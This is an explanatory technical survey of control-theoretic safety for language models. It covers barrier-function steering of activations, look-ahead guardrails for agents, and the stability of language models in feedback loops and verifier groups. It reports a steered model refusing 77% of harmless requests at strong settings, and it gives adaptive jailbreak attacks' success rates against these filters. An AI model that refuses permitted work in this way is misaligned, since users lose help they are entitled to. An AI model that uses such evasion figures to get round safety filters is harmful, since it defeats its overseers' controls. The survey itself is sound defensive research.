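The designer first chooses a safe set of permitted states. A barrier function b describes this set by being zero or positive inside it and negative outside. The set is forward invariant if every trajectory that starts inside stays inside. In discrete time, one way to guarantee this is to require at every step that

b(x(t+1)) ≥ (1 − α) b(x(t)), with α between 0 and 1

If b is nonnegative now, it therefore stays nonnegative at every later step. A small α lets the state approach the boundary only slowly, while α = 1 lets it reach the boundary in one step. In continuous time, b's rate of change must be at least −αb.

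In the running example, x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + w(t), suppose x must never exceed 1. Then b(x) = 1 − x, and we can take α = 0.5. At x = 0.5, the next state with no control or disturbance would be 0.6. This reduces b from 0.5 to 0.4, and the condition allows b to fall as low as 0.25, so the filter does nothing. At x = 0.9, the next state would be 1.08, but the condition allows x to be at most 0.95, so the smallest sufficient correction is u = −0.13.

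With many inputs, the condition usually takes the form a·u ≥ c, where the vector a describes how strongly each input affects b. If u₀ is the input the system would have used anyway, the filter solves a quadratic program: minimise ‖u − u₀‖² subject to a·u ≥ c. The permitted inputs lie on one side of a flat boundary, and the shortest path to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, so the answer is

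u = u₀ + max(0, (c − a·u₀)/‖a‖²) a

For example, if a = (3, 4) and a·u₀ falls short of c by 1, the correction is (0.12, 0.16), which has length 0.2. If a were ten times shorter, the correction would be ten times longer. The correction can therefore become arbitrarily large near states where the inputs hardly affect b.

The barrier condition doesn't keep the state away from the boundary. Starting at 0.9, the filtered state moves to 0.95, 0.975 and so on toward the boundary at 1. A constant disturbance of 0.05 then pushes it out of the safe set, and it settles at 1.1. If the designer uses b(x) = 0.9 − x, which adds a margin of 0.1, the state settles at exactly 1 under the same disturbance. The designer can also keep the original b and require its value at each step to be 0.05 higher than the condition's minimum. Both methods require a known limit on the disturbance.

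### State, safe set and action

For a language model, researchers have to decide what the state is, which states are safe and what the filter may change. SaP (Chen, As and Krause, 2025, *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*) and BarrierSteer (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026, *Barrier Steering*) each work with activations in a single layer. ReGuard (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025, *From Refusal to Recovery*) works with the consequences of an agent's actions.

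| Method | State | Safe set | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaP | activations at the current token | activations that satisfy a list of learned inequalities | replace the activations with nearby safe ones |
| BarrierSteer | activations at the current token | activations to which several learned networks all give a value of zero or more | change how the activations move between tokens |
| ReGuard | recent observations and actions, as text | situations from which some course of action avoids failure | replace the agent's proposed action |

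### Learned constraints on activations

SaP passes the activations through a small encoder (a matrix followed by ReLU) and learns a set of linear inequalities on the result. Training adjusts the inequalities so that safe text satisfies all of them and unsafe text violates at least one. During generation, SaP checks the activations at each token. If they violate an inequality, it runs a few optimisation steps to search for the smallest change to the activations that satisfies all the inequalities.

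Chen, As and Krause tested SaP on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests and of methods for tricking models into answering them. SaP reduced the average success rate of nine such attacks from 12.9% to 0.3% on Llama2-7B, from 55.8% to 3.3% on Ministral-8B and from 27.6% to 11.8% on Qwen2-1.5B. Scores on MMLU barely changed. Under many attacks, however, SaP could make the output incoherent, especially on Ministral, and incoherent answers count as successful defences because they are harmless.

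Solving the optimisation exactly at every token would keep the corrected activations inside the safe set, but a few approximate steps may not reach it. Chen, As and Krause state that the method still lacks a rigorous theory.

BarrierSteer replaces the inequalities with five-layer neural networks and uses the barrier condition. It treats the difference between the activations at two successive tokens, h(t) − h(t−1), as the model's own input u₀. If any barrier is negative, the program calculates the u nearest to u₀ that satisfies the condition and replaces h(t) with h(t−1) + u. Unlike PID Steering's fixed vectors, the correction depends on the current activations. The closed-form solution takes about 2.4 milliseconds per corrected token, compared with 191 milliseconds for SaP with 100 optimisation steps.

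The table shows results for BarrierSteer with α = 0.01. The fixed attacks are the nine types that supplied the training data, applied to harmful requests not used in training. The adaptive attack optimises its prompts against the defended model. GSM8K is a test of school mathematics. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Fixed attacks, before | After | Adaptive attack, before | After | GSM8K, before | After |
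|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 | 0.0 | 70 | 53 | 74.2 | 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 | 0.8 | 74 | 20 | 64.2 | 62.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 | 1.3 | 72 | 2 | 20.9 | 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 | 0.7 | 62 | 25 | 24.9 | 13.0 |

BarrierSteer blocked nearly all the fixed attacks, but the adaptive attack still succeeded about half the time on Gemma. Croce and colleagues found the same pattern for image classifiers, though BarrierSteer resisted the adaptive attack much better on the other three models.

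The models lost little usefulness, except for Qwen, whose mathematics score fell by almost half. SaP and two simpler steering methods lowered that score by about as much, and reducing α to 0.001 didn't restore it. The cause may therefore be something these steering methods share, rather than the barriers themselves.

A larger α gives more protection but makes the model less useful. With α = 1, the adaptive attack succeeded against Qwen only 3% of the time. But the model refused 77% of a set of harmless requests, up from 28% without steering, and its MMLU score fell from 55.7% to 37.8%.

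### Combining barriers

Tran and colleagues also trained one barrier for each of 14 kinds of harm, such as fraud, violence and privacy violations, and tested them together on 1,120 new prompts. Without steering, Qwen2-1.5B gave harmful responses to 22.8% of the prompts. A single barrier reduced the rate to 4.7% on average, even though most of the prompts belonged to categories it hadn't been trained on.

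To combine the barriers, BarrierSteer uses a smooth approximation of their minimum:

B(h) = −(1/κ) ln Σ e^(−κbₖ(h))

B never exceeds the smallest bₖ, so if B ≥ 0, every barrier is nonnegative. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses for this and two other ways of combining the barriers, and for linear barriers as well as the neural networks.

| Combination | Neural barriers | Linear barriers |
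|---|---|---|
| Smooth minimum, κ = 0.01 | 0.86 | 2.89 |
| All 14 conditions in one quadratic program | 1.82 | 8.87 |
| Only the two most violated conditions | 10.60 | 12.44 |

The neural barriers did better in every row. SaP's results also suggest that some nonlinearity helps. The average attack success rate on Ministral was 1.7% with SaP's encoder and 51.5% without it.

The 0.86% figure probably comes more from strong steering than from combining the barriers accurately. If all 14 barriers equal zero, their true minimum is zero, but B is −ln(14)/κ, which is −0.03 for κ = 100 and −264 for κ = 0.01. With κ = 0.01, B is therefore far below zero even in states that are safe according to every barrier, unless the barriers' values run into the hundreds. The program checks the individual barriers before it intervenes, but when it intervenes, it steers much harder than the violation requires. With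 κ = 50, which makes B almost equal to the true minimum, the harmful rate was 7.6%, worse than the average for a single barrier.

This experiment also used α = 1, the setting at which Qwen refused 77% of harmless requests in the other test. Since that test used different barriers and a different κ, the refusal rate here could be higher or lower. The results for the 14 barriers include only the rates of harmful output, so they don't show how useful the model remained.

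### What the barrier theorem covers

Tran and colleagues prove that each correction satisfies the barrier condition for B. They conclude that activations inside the safe set stay there and that, outside it, the violation shrinks to at most e^(−α) times its previous size at each step. With α = 0.01, the guaranteed reduction is only about 1% per token, so about 37% of a violation could remain after 100 tokens.

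The conclusion also depends on a local approximation. The proof uses the slope of B at one point, but the correction moves the activations a finite distance, over which the slope can change. For example, let b(h) = 1 − h² and α = 1. At h = 0.9, b is 0.19 and its slope is −1.8, so the condition allows a step of 0.19/1.8, or about 0.106. That step moves h to about 1.006, which is outside the safe set. In a real model, the whole network also computes new activations for the next token, rather than moving the corrected ones a small distance.

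BarrierSteer has no margin at run time either. Training pushes the barriers below zero by a set amount on unsafe examples, but the steering threshold in the experiments was exactly zero.

### Guardrails that look ahead

For an agent that buys things or drives a car, a harmless-looking action can make later harm unavoidable. Suppose a shopping cart contains items costing $40, $30, $20, $15 and $10, the budget is $50, and the agent can remove two items before checkout. Removing the $40 and $30 items leaves $45. If the agent first removes the $10 item, the total falls, so the removal would pass a check of that step alone. But with one removal left, the lowest total the agent can reach is $65.

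Pandya and colleagues define safety through outcomes. A margin function measures the distance from failure, such as a shopper's budget minus the cart's total, or the distance from a car to the nearest obstacle. The safety value of a situation is the smallest margin the agent will reach if it acts as safely as possible from then on. The safe set contains every situation whose safety value is zero or more, so from each, at least one action leads to another safe situation.

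ReGuard, a fine-tuned language model with 1 billion parameters, learns this value by reinforcement learning in a simulator. For each action an agent proposes, it estimates how large the smallest future margin could still be if the best actions followed. If the estimate is positive, the action goes ahead. Otherwise ReGuard substitutes an action of its own. It doesn't look for the smallest change to the proposed action, as the quadratic program does, because an action halfway between "steer left" and "steer right" may lead straight into the obstacle.

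In a driving simulation with text descriptions of the road, ReGuard's own policy reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A version with direct access to the car's position succeeded in 85.2%, and GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no special training, succeeded in 39.5%. However, ReGuard's errors tended to be unsafe actions classified as safe. It classified as unsafe only 56% of the actions from which its recovery policy couldn't prevent a failure.

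The same guardrail also improved the success rates of three other language models when it supervised their driving. Pandya and colleagues compared it with a monitor they trained to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. Pairing that monitor with a good recovery policy hardly helped, because the monitor's alarms often came too late to avoid the crash.

Another experiment tested how well ReGuard could persuade a driver, simulated by a language model, with spoken-style advice. ReGuard was given the correct manoeuvre. Failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4%, but only from 67.8% to 57.1% when the driver ignored any advice that didn't sound urgent.

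The shopping evidence is weaker. ReGuard kept seven of eight test carts within budget, as did GPT-4o without special training, while ReGuard's base model kept five. Pandya and colleagues also note that the method needs a reliable simulator and that each guardrail works for one fixed definition of safety. Because the value is learned, none of these results is a certificate.

### A barrier that requires clearance

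In *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, Silvestre, Abella and Tabuada (2025) model the transformer as a system that changes continuously with depth, and prove that a filter can enforce many kinds of barrier by changing only the first token's vector. But their filter, like the one in the running example, lets the state come arbitrarily close to the boundary, so Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) add a margin in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*.

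In their model, a classifier gives the last token's vector a toxicity score, which must stay below a threshold γ. The clearance c is γ minus the score. Singh and colleagues choose a minimum clearance ε and a higher target c*, and define

V(c) = ln( c/(c − ε) )

This is a barrier Lyapunov function. It grows without limit as c falls towards ε, so keeping V finite keeps c above ε. The filter requires V to shrink exponentially towards its value at c*, which means that the clearance must change at a rate of at least

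w(c) = β (V(c) − V(c*)) / |V′(c)|

where β sets the speed of recovery. With their settings of γ = 0.5, ε = 0.1, c* = 0.3 and β = 2, a clearance of 0.2 must grow at a rate of at least 0.115, while one of 0.4 may shrink at a rate of up to 0.28.

The filter can't set this rate directly, because changing the first token alters, through attention, how the last token moves, which affects the clearance's acceleration. Singh and colleagues therefore apply a barrier condition to the surplus s, the actual rate minus w(c). In the test, s must change at a rate of at least −s. If s starts at zero or above, it stays there, so the clearance's rate of change never falls below w(c). A quadratic program like the one above finds the smallest change to the first token that meets this condition.

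The theorem states that the clearance never falls below its starting value or c*, whichever is lower. This is a stronger promise than staying above ε, but it rests on several assumptions:

- Depth is continuous and the filter acts at every instant. Real models have a finite number of layers.
- The classifier's score is smooth, which rules out relu networks. A smooth substitute can take its place, but if the two scores differ by up to 0.03, a margin of 0.1 for the substitute guarantees only 0.07 for the original.
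- The change to the first token can be as large as necessary.
- The first token must be able to influence the score at every state the model visits. This excludes states where the classifier's slope is zero, including the one with the lowest possible score.

### The disturbance budget

Singh and colleagues allow a disturbance of size at most δ, but only if it enters through the first token, as the control does. This covers errors in applying the correction but not errors in the model of the later tokens, for which they only sketch an argument.

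Let L be the largest gain from the first token's input to the acceleration of the clearance. The disturbance can then reduce the acceleration by at most Lδ. If the filter demands this much extra acceleration, the original guarantee still holds. Without the extra demand, the surplus in the test can fall to −Lδ, so the clearance is certain to recover only where w(c) exceeds Lδ. With the settings above, w(c) peaks at about 0.117, so the disturbance budget is δ = 0.117/L. The formulas give the following guarantees for a clearance that starts at or above the level shown:

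| Lδ | Guaranteed clearance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.05 | 0.27 |
| 0.10 | 0.23 |
| 0.117 | 0.185 |
| above 0.117 | none above the margin |

The guarantee weakens gradually within the budget and no longer holds beyond it. L is the worst case over the whole region, so the true tolerance may be higher.

### The two-token test

Singh and colleagues tested the filter on a transformer with two tokens and one attention head. Each token is a point on a circle, and the toxicity score is 1 minus the cosine of the last token's angle from a safe direction. The score reaches the threshold of 0.5 at 60 degrees, and the margin begins at about 53 degrees.

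Over 150 trials without disturbances, the median smallest clearance from the threshold was 0.340, compared with 0.080 for the earlier filter, which means the token typically stayed within about 33 degrees of the safe direction instead of 55. The score never crossed the threshold with either filter. The extra clearance required raising the average size of the control signal (its root mean square) from 0.43 to 24.2.

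In two of the 150 trials (1.3%), the clearance still fell below the margin of 0.1. Singh and colleagues suggest this happened because the simulation updates the correction at intervals and holds it constant in between, while the theorem assumes continuous updates. Near the margin, the required rate w(c) changes steeply with the clearance, so a correction can become outdated within a single interval. The large control signals make this explanation plausible, but the researchers haven't yet checked whether shorter intervals prevent the breaches.

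Singh and colleagues also ran 40 trials at each of several disturbance levels, using disturbances chosen to do harm and dropping the extra demand on acceleration. At δ = 0.10, the score crossed the threshold in 18% of trials with the new filter and 55% with the earlier one. The new filter breached its margin in 42% of trials. At δ = 0.20, the score crossed the threshold in 65% of trials with the new filter and 78% with the earlier one. The theorem covers δ = 0.10 only if L is at most about 1.17. Singh and colleagues say that the simulation doesn't confirm the budget.

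The test would be more useful if it also included the earlier filter with a stricter threshold. In the running example, lowering that threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 would also create a margin of 0.1. The new filter does more, because it restores the clearance to 0.3, but the results don't show how much of the improvement a stricter threshold would have achieved, or with what drawbacks.

### The score and the text

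The barrier Lyapunov theorem concerns the classifier's score for a vector inside an idealised transformer. It does not cover the later steps, in which a real model turns that vector into probabilities and samples a token. Singh and colleagues make no claim about deployed language models. Even if the score were guaranteed to stay low, a model could still produce toxic text that the classifier wrongly gives a low score.

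Steering can make such mistakes more likely. The quadratic program finds the smallest change to the activations that improves the score, and an attacker trying to fool the classifier with a small perturbation solves almost the same problem. The correction may therefore change the score without changing the meaning of the text. This might explain why, in the SaP experiments, an ordinary neural network was better than SaP at recognising unsafe text from Llama2's activations (97% accuracy versus 91%) but worse as a guide for steering.

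Harmful-output rates are better evidence than internal scores because they are measured on the finished text, and BarrierSteer clearly changes what the models write. But the HarmBench classifier that judged the responses also labelled the training data, so both the barriers and the evaluation can miss any kind of harm that the classifier misses. A labelling mistake that runs through a whole preference dataset can cause the same problem.

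## What happens when a language model is one part of a larger feedback loop?

The barrier theorems in the previous section concern a single model's activations. In many applications, the model's output changes something outside the model, such as a robot's target or another model's answer, and the result becomes new input to the model. Whether this larger loop is stable depends on how wrong the model's answers can be and how late they arrive.

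### A slow supervisor over a fast controller

A language model can take seconds to answer, but a drone's controller has to act many times per second. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, find that engineers therefore usually make the language model a supervisor. A conventional controller runs the machine, and the model occasionally changes the controller's settings, such as its target, constraints or gain. Between calls to the model, the controller keeps the last settings it received.

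Du and Chan point out that most of the model's faults have counterparts in networked control, the study of feedback over unreliable communication links.

| Fault of the language model | Counterpart in networked control | Existing method of analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Slow answer | Delay | Lyapunov functions that include the recent past |
| Failed call or timeout | Lost packet | Models of random packet loss |
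| Output made of tokens | Quantisation (rounding to a fixed set of values) | Quantised control |
| Calls at irregular times | Event-triggered sampling | Rules for when to sample |
| Hallucination (a plausible but wrong answer) | Disturbance | Input-to-state stability |

A hallucination doesn't count as a lost packet because the controller can't detect it. When a call to the language model fails, the controller detects the failure and keeps its previous settings, but it uses a wrong answer as it would a correct one.

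### Input-to-state stability

Input-to-state stability, the property that the PID Steering theorem claimed, has a formal definition. For every starting state x(0) and every disturbance d, it requires that

‖x(t)‖ ≤ β(‖x(0)‖, t) + γ(max ‖d‖)

where β shrinks to zero over time and γ, which is zero for no disturbance, grows with the disturbance. In the running example, x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + w(t), the first term is 0.5ᵗ|x(0)| and the second is 2 max|w|.

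Now let a language model choose the target r for this plant. The controller u = −0.7x + 0.5r gives x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 0.5r, which settles at r. If the best target is r* and the model's choice is wrong by δ, then

|x(t) − r*| ≤ 0.5ᵗ|x(0) − r*| + max|δ|

If the model's targets are never wrong by more than 1, the state ends up within 1 of the best target. Proving this requires only a limit on the model's error, not knowledge of how the model works.

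Du and Chan turn this reasoning into a general template. It requires that the loop be input-to-state stable with ideal settings, and that any error in the settings change the control signal by at most a fixed multiple of that error. If the model's error is also bounded, the state should stay within limits that widen as the error bound or the time between calls grows. They call this "a design template, not a theorem", because each real system needs its own assumptions.

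Nobody can yet supply the assumed error bound in general. Language models can assign high probability to wrong answers, so their output probabilities don't reveal their error rate. (The next section discusses why the error is hard to bound.) Conformal prediction, a partial remedy, uses a model's past errors to decide when a planner should defer its decision. Du and Chan report that no current method, including this one, gives the uniform bound that the template needs.

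The template requires only that large errors be improbable, which is weaker than a strict bound. Suppose one call in 10,000 returns a badly wrong target and the supervisor makes one call per minute. If the errors are independent, there is about a 13% chance of at least one in a day. The damage depends on how long the wrong target stays in use. If the model returns 200 instead of 20, the state in the example moves by 90 in one step and by about 174 in five.

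When the model outputs a target, the engineer can supply the missing bound on its error by limiting which targets the controller accepts. If the controller accepts only targets between 15 and 25, and the best target lies in that range, the error can't exceed 10 whatever the model returns. Du and Chan recommend putting filters of this kind between the model and the machine, including barrier functions like those in the previous section. The guarantee then comes from the filter, which doesn't ensure that the model chooses well within the permitted range.

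### Settings that change the loop itself

Du and Chan also list controller gains among the settings a model might choose, and these are more dangerous than targets. In the running example with u = −kx, if the model returns k = 0.1 instead of 0.7, the multiplier becomes 1.1 and the state diverges, even though the gain is off by only 0.6.

The template fails here because the error in the control signal is 0.6x, which grows with the state, so no fixed multiple of the error in k bounds it for all states. An engineer should therefore treat a wrong gain as model error and use a stability margin or the small-gain theorem. For this plant, any constant k between 0.2 and 2.2 keeps the loop stable.

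When a loop has more than one state variable, switching between settings that are each stable can make it unstable. The matrices [0.5, 2 ; 0, 0.5] and [0.5, 0 ; 2, 0.5] from the discussion of sequence models each describe a stable loop. If a supervisor switches between them at every step, the state can grow about 4.5-fold every two steps. If each is kept for at least five steps, deviations die away, so a supervisor that switches rarely is safer in this respect than one that reacts quickly.

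Control theory offers two ways to rule out this kind of instability. The first is to find a single Lyapunov function that decreases under every permitted setting, in which case the order and timing of the switches don't matter. *LLMs-guided adaptive compensator* (2025) uses a common Lyapunov function for a related purpose, to check whether a compensator designed with a language model would stabilise a family of plants. The second is to impose conditions on every change. *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps* (2026) proves input-to-state stability for a neural controller that changes at fixed times, provided each update meets the theorem's conditions. Du and Chan note that researchers have hardly analysed stability across switches triggered by language models.

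### Which systems have guarantees

Du and Chan's main finding is that guarantees weaken as the model gets closer to the fast loop. LLM4PLC is the farthest from it of their three examples. Its language model writes code for industrial controllers, and engineers verify the code before use. SayCan, a robot planner, is in the middle. Its language model proposes skills, and a learned function filters out those the robot can't carry out in its current situation. RT-2 is the closest. It outputs robot actions directly and has essentially no formal guarantee.

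*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents AESOP, a supervisor for robots such as delivery drones. AESOP has to handle hazards that ordinary sensors don't represent, such as burning debris on a landing site. The system has a theorem about late answers from the language model.

AESOP splits the work between a fast detector and a slow language model. The detector converts a description of the scene into a vector and compares it with vectors from earlier, uneventful operation. If the scene looks unusual, the system prompts the language model to choose whether to continue or retreat to one of several recovery regions, such as an empty field.

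The drone must still be able to reach every one of these regions when the model's answer arrives. The planner therefore computes one route to each region and requires all the routes to share their first K steps, where K is the longest time the model may take. The drone follows the shared part while it waits, which usually makes it slow down.

According to the theorem, the drone always stays within its physical constraints and reaches the region the model chose within T + 1 steps of the alarm, where T is the planning horizon. The drone reached the chosen region in all 500 simulated scenarios. It did so in only 23% of scenarios with a planner that prepared fallbacks but did not account for the model's delay, and in 15% with one that began planning a recovery only after detecting the danger.

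The guarantee depends on the answer arriving in time. The simulations allowed 1.5 seconds, but on the hardware platform GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 3.1 seconds and GPT-4 averaged 18.9 seconds when they reasoned step by step. At its average simulated speed of 2.5 m/s, the drone travels about 4 metres in 1.5 seconds and about 47 metres in 18.9 seconds. Sinha and colleagues leave open what the system should do if an answer misses the deadline. Newer models may be faster, but K has to cover the slowest answer rather than the average.

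The theorem also assumes that the drone follows its equations exactly, with no disturbance such as wind, and it doesn't guarantee that the model makes the right choice. In a text-based test with an air taxi, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of dangerous situations and 10% of harmless ones. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these error rates are mainly of historical interest, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee a better model's choices either.

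Engineers define AESOP's recovery regions. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) tries to remove this dependence on engineers with a system that generates its own fallback plans. For groups of robots, Du and Chan describe SwarmGPT, in which a language model proposes a choreography for drones and an optimisation program corrects it for safety. They consider a certified filter around the model to be the only design that gives multi-agent systems a real safety guarantee today.

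### Corrections that arrive late

A supervisor that reacts to the machine's behaviour creates a second feedback loop around the first, and the fast controller's certificate doesn't cover it. Suppose the machine settles between calls but stops at a distance e from where it should be. At each call, the language model shifts the target by k times the error it sees. If its information is d calls old, the error follows

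e(t+1) = e(t) − k e(t−d)

The same equation can describe language models that check one another. Suppose a group of models estimates a quantity over several rounds, and a verifier compares their estimates with evidence. Here e is the distance from the truth, k is the strength of the correction, and d is how many rounds old the checked estimate is.

Without delay, k = 0.5 halves the error every round. With a delay of five rounds, the same correction makes the error grow. Suppose the error is 1 now and was 1 for the past five rounds. It reaches zero after two rounds, but the verifier is still reacting to the old error of 1 and keeps subtracting 0.5. By round 7 the error is −2.25. The corrections in the other direction also last too long, and by round 17 the error is about +4.6.

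A stronger correction makes this worse because it moves the estimate further before the verifier sees the effect. To find the strength at which the loop becomes unstable, try a solution of the form e(t) = zᵗ, where z is a complex number. Substituting it gives

zᵈ(z − 1) = −k

The loop is stable if every solution z has absolute value below 1. For a small positive k, this is the case. As k rises, stability ends when a solution first reaches absolute value 1, so that z = e^(iθ) for some angle θ. At that point the two sides of the equation must match in both size and angle:

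- The size of z − 1 is 2 sin(θ/2), which must equal k.
- The angle of the left-hand side is dθ + θ/2 + π/2, which must equal π, the angle of a negative number.

The second condition gives θ = π/(2d + 1) as the first crossing. Putting this into the first condition gives the limit

k < 2 sin( π / (4d + 2) )

At the limit, the error repeats every 2π/θ = 4d + 2 rounds. A weaker correction can still overshoot before it settles. The error can decay without changing sign only if the equation has a positive real solution z, which requires k to be at most dᵈ/(d+1)^(d+1).

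| Delay d, in rounds | Stable for k below | Rounds per cycle at the limit | Largest k without overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.618 | 10 | 0.148 |
| 5 | 0.285 | 22 | 0.067 |

For long delays, doubling the delay roughly halves the permitted strength. Avoiding overshoot also makes the group slow to correct itself. With a delay of five rounds and k = 0.067, the error eventually shrinks by only about 17% per round.

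The standard remedy for delay in control engineering is a Smith predictor, which subtracts the effect of corrections that the system has received but the measurement doesn't yet show. If the agents followed each correction exactly, the verifier could calculate the current error from the old one and act as though there were no delay. A simpler version for language models would be to check whether an agent still makes the claim that the verifier examined, and discard the correction if it doesn't.

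### Delayed verification in a group of models

*Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (Itkin, 2026) applies this kind of analysis to networks of language models. In the model, each agent's belief is a single number. Each round, the agent moves towards its neighbours' beliefs and receives a delayed correction. Some agents have verified evidence and always hold the true value, while faulty agents pull their neighbours towards a wrong one.

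If influence between agents is mutual, the network's behaviour splits into separate patterns, each of which follows

e(t+1) = a e(t) − k e(t−d) + g

Here g is the pull of the faulty agents. The number a depends on the network and lies between 0 and 1 if the agents move towards their neighbours in small enough steps. It is lower when the agents have stronger ties to those with evidence. With a delay of two rounds, the limit on k is (√(a² + 4) − a)/2. This is close to 0.618 when a is nearly 1 and 0.78 when a = 0.5, so stronger corrections are safe when the agents have strong ties to those with evidence.

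As with proportional steering, the correction leaves a lasting error, here g/(1 − a + k). The designer therefore can't just make k very small to avoid instability, because a smaller k leaves a larger error. Suppose a = 0.9 and g = 0.1. Without correction, the error settles at 1. With an immediate correction, k can approach 1.9, which reduces the error to about 0.05. With a delay of five rounds, k has to stay below about 0.34, so the error can't fall below about 0.23. The delay limits how accurate the group can become, even if the loop is stable.

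Delays in communication between the agents also affect stability. If communication and verification both take two rounds, the combined strength of the correction and the neighbours' pull must stay below 0.618 for the loop to be stable. Unequal delays can be worse than equal ones. For one pair of strengths, the loop is stable when both delays are one round but unstable when verification takes two rounds and communication is immediate. This counterexample appears in the revised version of a paper whose June 2026 abstract described equal delays as the most unstable case.

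The results don't cover one-way pipelines, in which one model writes, another checks and a third rewrites. Itkin notes that these pipelines need a separate analysis and that the limits above may be too loose for them.

### What Itkin's experiments found

Itkin's evidence comes from a single-author preprint, and the September 2026 revision is much more cautious than the June abstract. He first simulated a network without language models, in which the correction levels off for large errors. Oscillation began at about 1.02 times the predicted strength for delays of one, two and three rounds. The tested strengths were about 3% apart, so the simulation could not have shown closer agreement with the formula.

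In the main experiment with language models, groups of agents estimated the answers to eight numerical questions. A program suggested each correction, calculating it from the true answer and an old estimate with a strength of 0.5. The agents were instructed to follow these corrections and their peers, and to use no outside knowledge. According to the table above, a strength of 0.5 is stable without delay and unstable with a delay of five rounds.

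With Qwen3.6-35B, the standard deviation of the error over time was 0.055 without delay and 0.265 with delay, after scaling each answer to a common range. For all six models, the error varied more on average at the longer lag, and the difference was statistically significant for five. The table shows how often the group's estimate overshot the true answer, meaning its error was clearly positive at one point in the run and clearly negative at another.

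| Model | No delay | Delay of five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0% | 96% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 100% |
| Phi-4 | 4% | 96% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0% | 58% |

These results show that language models can pass on a delayed correction faithfully enough for the group to overshoot. They don't show that ordinary verification follows the same equation, because the program imposed the equation and the agents were told to follow it. Each run also lasted only 22 rounds, including the start. At this correction strength and delay, the ideal equation takes about 19 rounds to complete one cycle, so the runs were too short to show whether the oscillation would last or die away.

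Itkin calls the comparison exploratory. He had planned to include only runs in which the estimates moved by at least a set amount, but two models had no undelayed runs that met this condition. He also found an indexing error in the code, which meant that delays he had recorded as one and six rounds were really zero and five.

A second study used ordinary factual questions, 200 from each of two datasets. Three agents discussed each question with four others that always gave a wrong answer. The verifier was another copy of the same model, given a short passage of evidence. It checked either the current answers or those from five rounds earlier. The study measured how much the share of agents with a wrong answer varied over the last 24 rounds.

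The study didn't settle whether delay increases or reduces this variation. Agents often declined to answer, and those responses count as neither right nor wrong. Depending on how they are scored, the average change could be anywhere from −0.21 to +0.21 on the first dataset and from −0.14 to +0.13 on the second. The share of correct answers was about one percentage point higher with the delay on both datasets, but the uncertainty ranges included zero. The study also had no condition without a verifier, so we can't tell how much verification helped at either delay.

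Factual questions might behave differently from estimates, because an estimate can overshoot from too high to too low, while the number of wrong claims can't fall below zero. In the June abstract, Itkin concluded that factual answering eliminates the oscillation, but the proof in the revision covers only a simplified model in which nothing pushes the agents towards error. With a constant push towards error, the error in the same model can cycle through 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 1 indefinitely. A group with persistently faulty members could therefore still oscillate, although the factual study doesn't show that real groups do.

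### Evidence from other researchers

There is little independent evidence on this question. Itkin's earlier paper, *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), simulates agents that respond to an outdated alarm signal. It explores the same mechanism, but it is by the same author and doesn't test language models that verify claims.

Itkin also reviews studies by other researchers, some showing that networked language models move towards agreement at a rate that depends on the network, and others that debate between models can make their answers less accurate over successive rounds. According to Itkin, none of these studies models a delay in verification, so they neither confirm nor contradict his limits. Du and Chan report a similar gap for groups of robots and vehicles, where researchers use language models heavily but almost never prove that the group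 as a whole is stable.

For a stronger test, researchers could first measure how far agents in a working system move in response to a verifier and how old the verifier's information is. They could then change only the delay and see whether oscillation begins where the formula predicts. With a delay of five rounds, a single cycle at the stability limit lasts 22 rounds, so the runs would need to be much longer than that.

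## Which assumptions of robust control do large language models break?

The stability template in the previous section works only if someone can bound the error in a language model's answers. That bound is hard to supply because the theorems of robust control assume things that language models don't provide: a distance between states, a single clock, bounded disturbances, a system that behaves the same way in tests and in use, and an error that engineers can measure.

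### A distance between texts

Nearly every bound so far compares two lengths, such as the change in a network's output and the change in its input. For a temperature or an angle, a small change in the number is also a small change in what matters. For text, the number of words changed is a poor measure of the change in meaning. "Take the tablets with food" and "Don't take the tablets with food" differ by one word and mean opposite things. "Have something to eat when you take your medicine" means almost the same as the first but shares few words with it.

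Pakniyat (2026) points out in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* that neither a distance between token sequences nor one between their vectors generally measures how wrong an answer is. Lipschitz bounds on vectors remain valid, but they may not cover any other text, because each token has one fixed vector and the possible inputs are therefore isolated points. For example, if the certified radius is 0.3 and the nearest other token's vector is 0.5 away, the certificate covers only the original text. Maloyan (2026) writes in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* that robustness theory for images is hard to transfer to language because tokens are discrete and text is generated step by step.

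Pakniyat partly repairs this by measuring error in the task instead of the text. A function extracts a value from each completed claim, and the error is that value's distance from the correct one. If the answer should be 20 and the text says 23, the error is 3. A half-finished sentence has no error yet, and a malformed claim has an infinite one. This gives control theory a quantity to bound, but only for tasks with a reference answer.

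### Sensitivity to harmless rewording

A robust model should at least give the same answer when only the wording of a question changes. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Question, Different Answers*, using 13 models on factual and mathematical questions. A language model paraphrased each question, and two automatic checks removed paraphrases that changed its meaning. The tested models didn't sample at random, so chance can't explain why a model's answers differed between paraphrases.

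Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 percentage points. But for up to 23% of questions, the grade on the original wording differed from the most common grade across all wordings, and up to 47% of the question sets contained conflicting grades. The average changes little because the questions a model newly gets right offset those it newly gets wrong.

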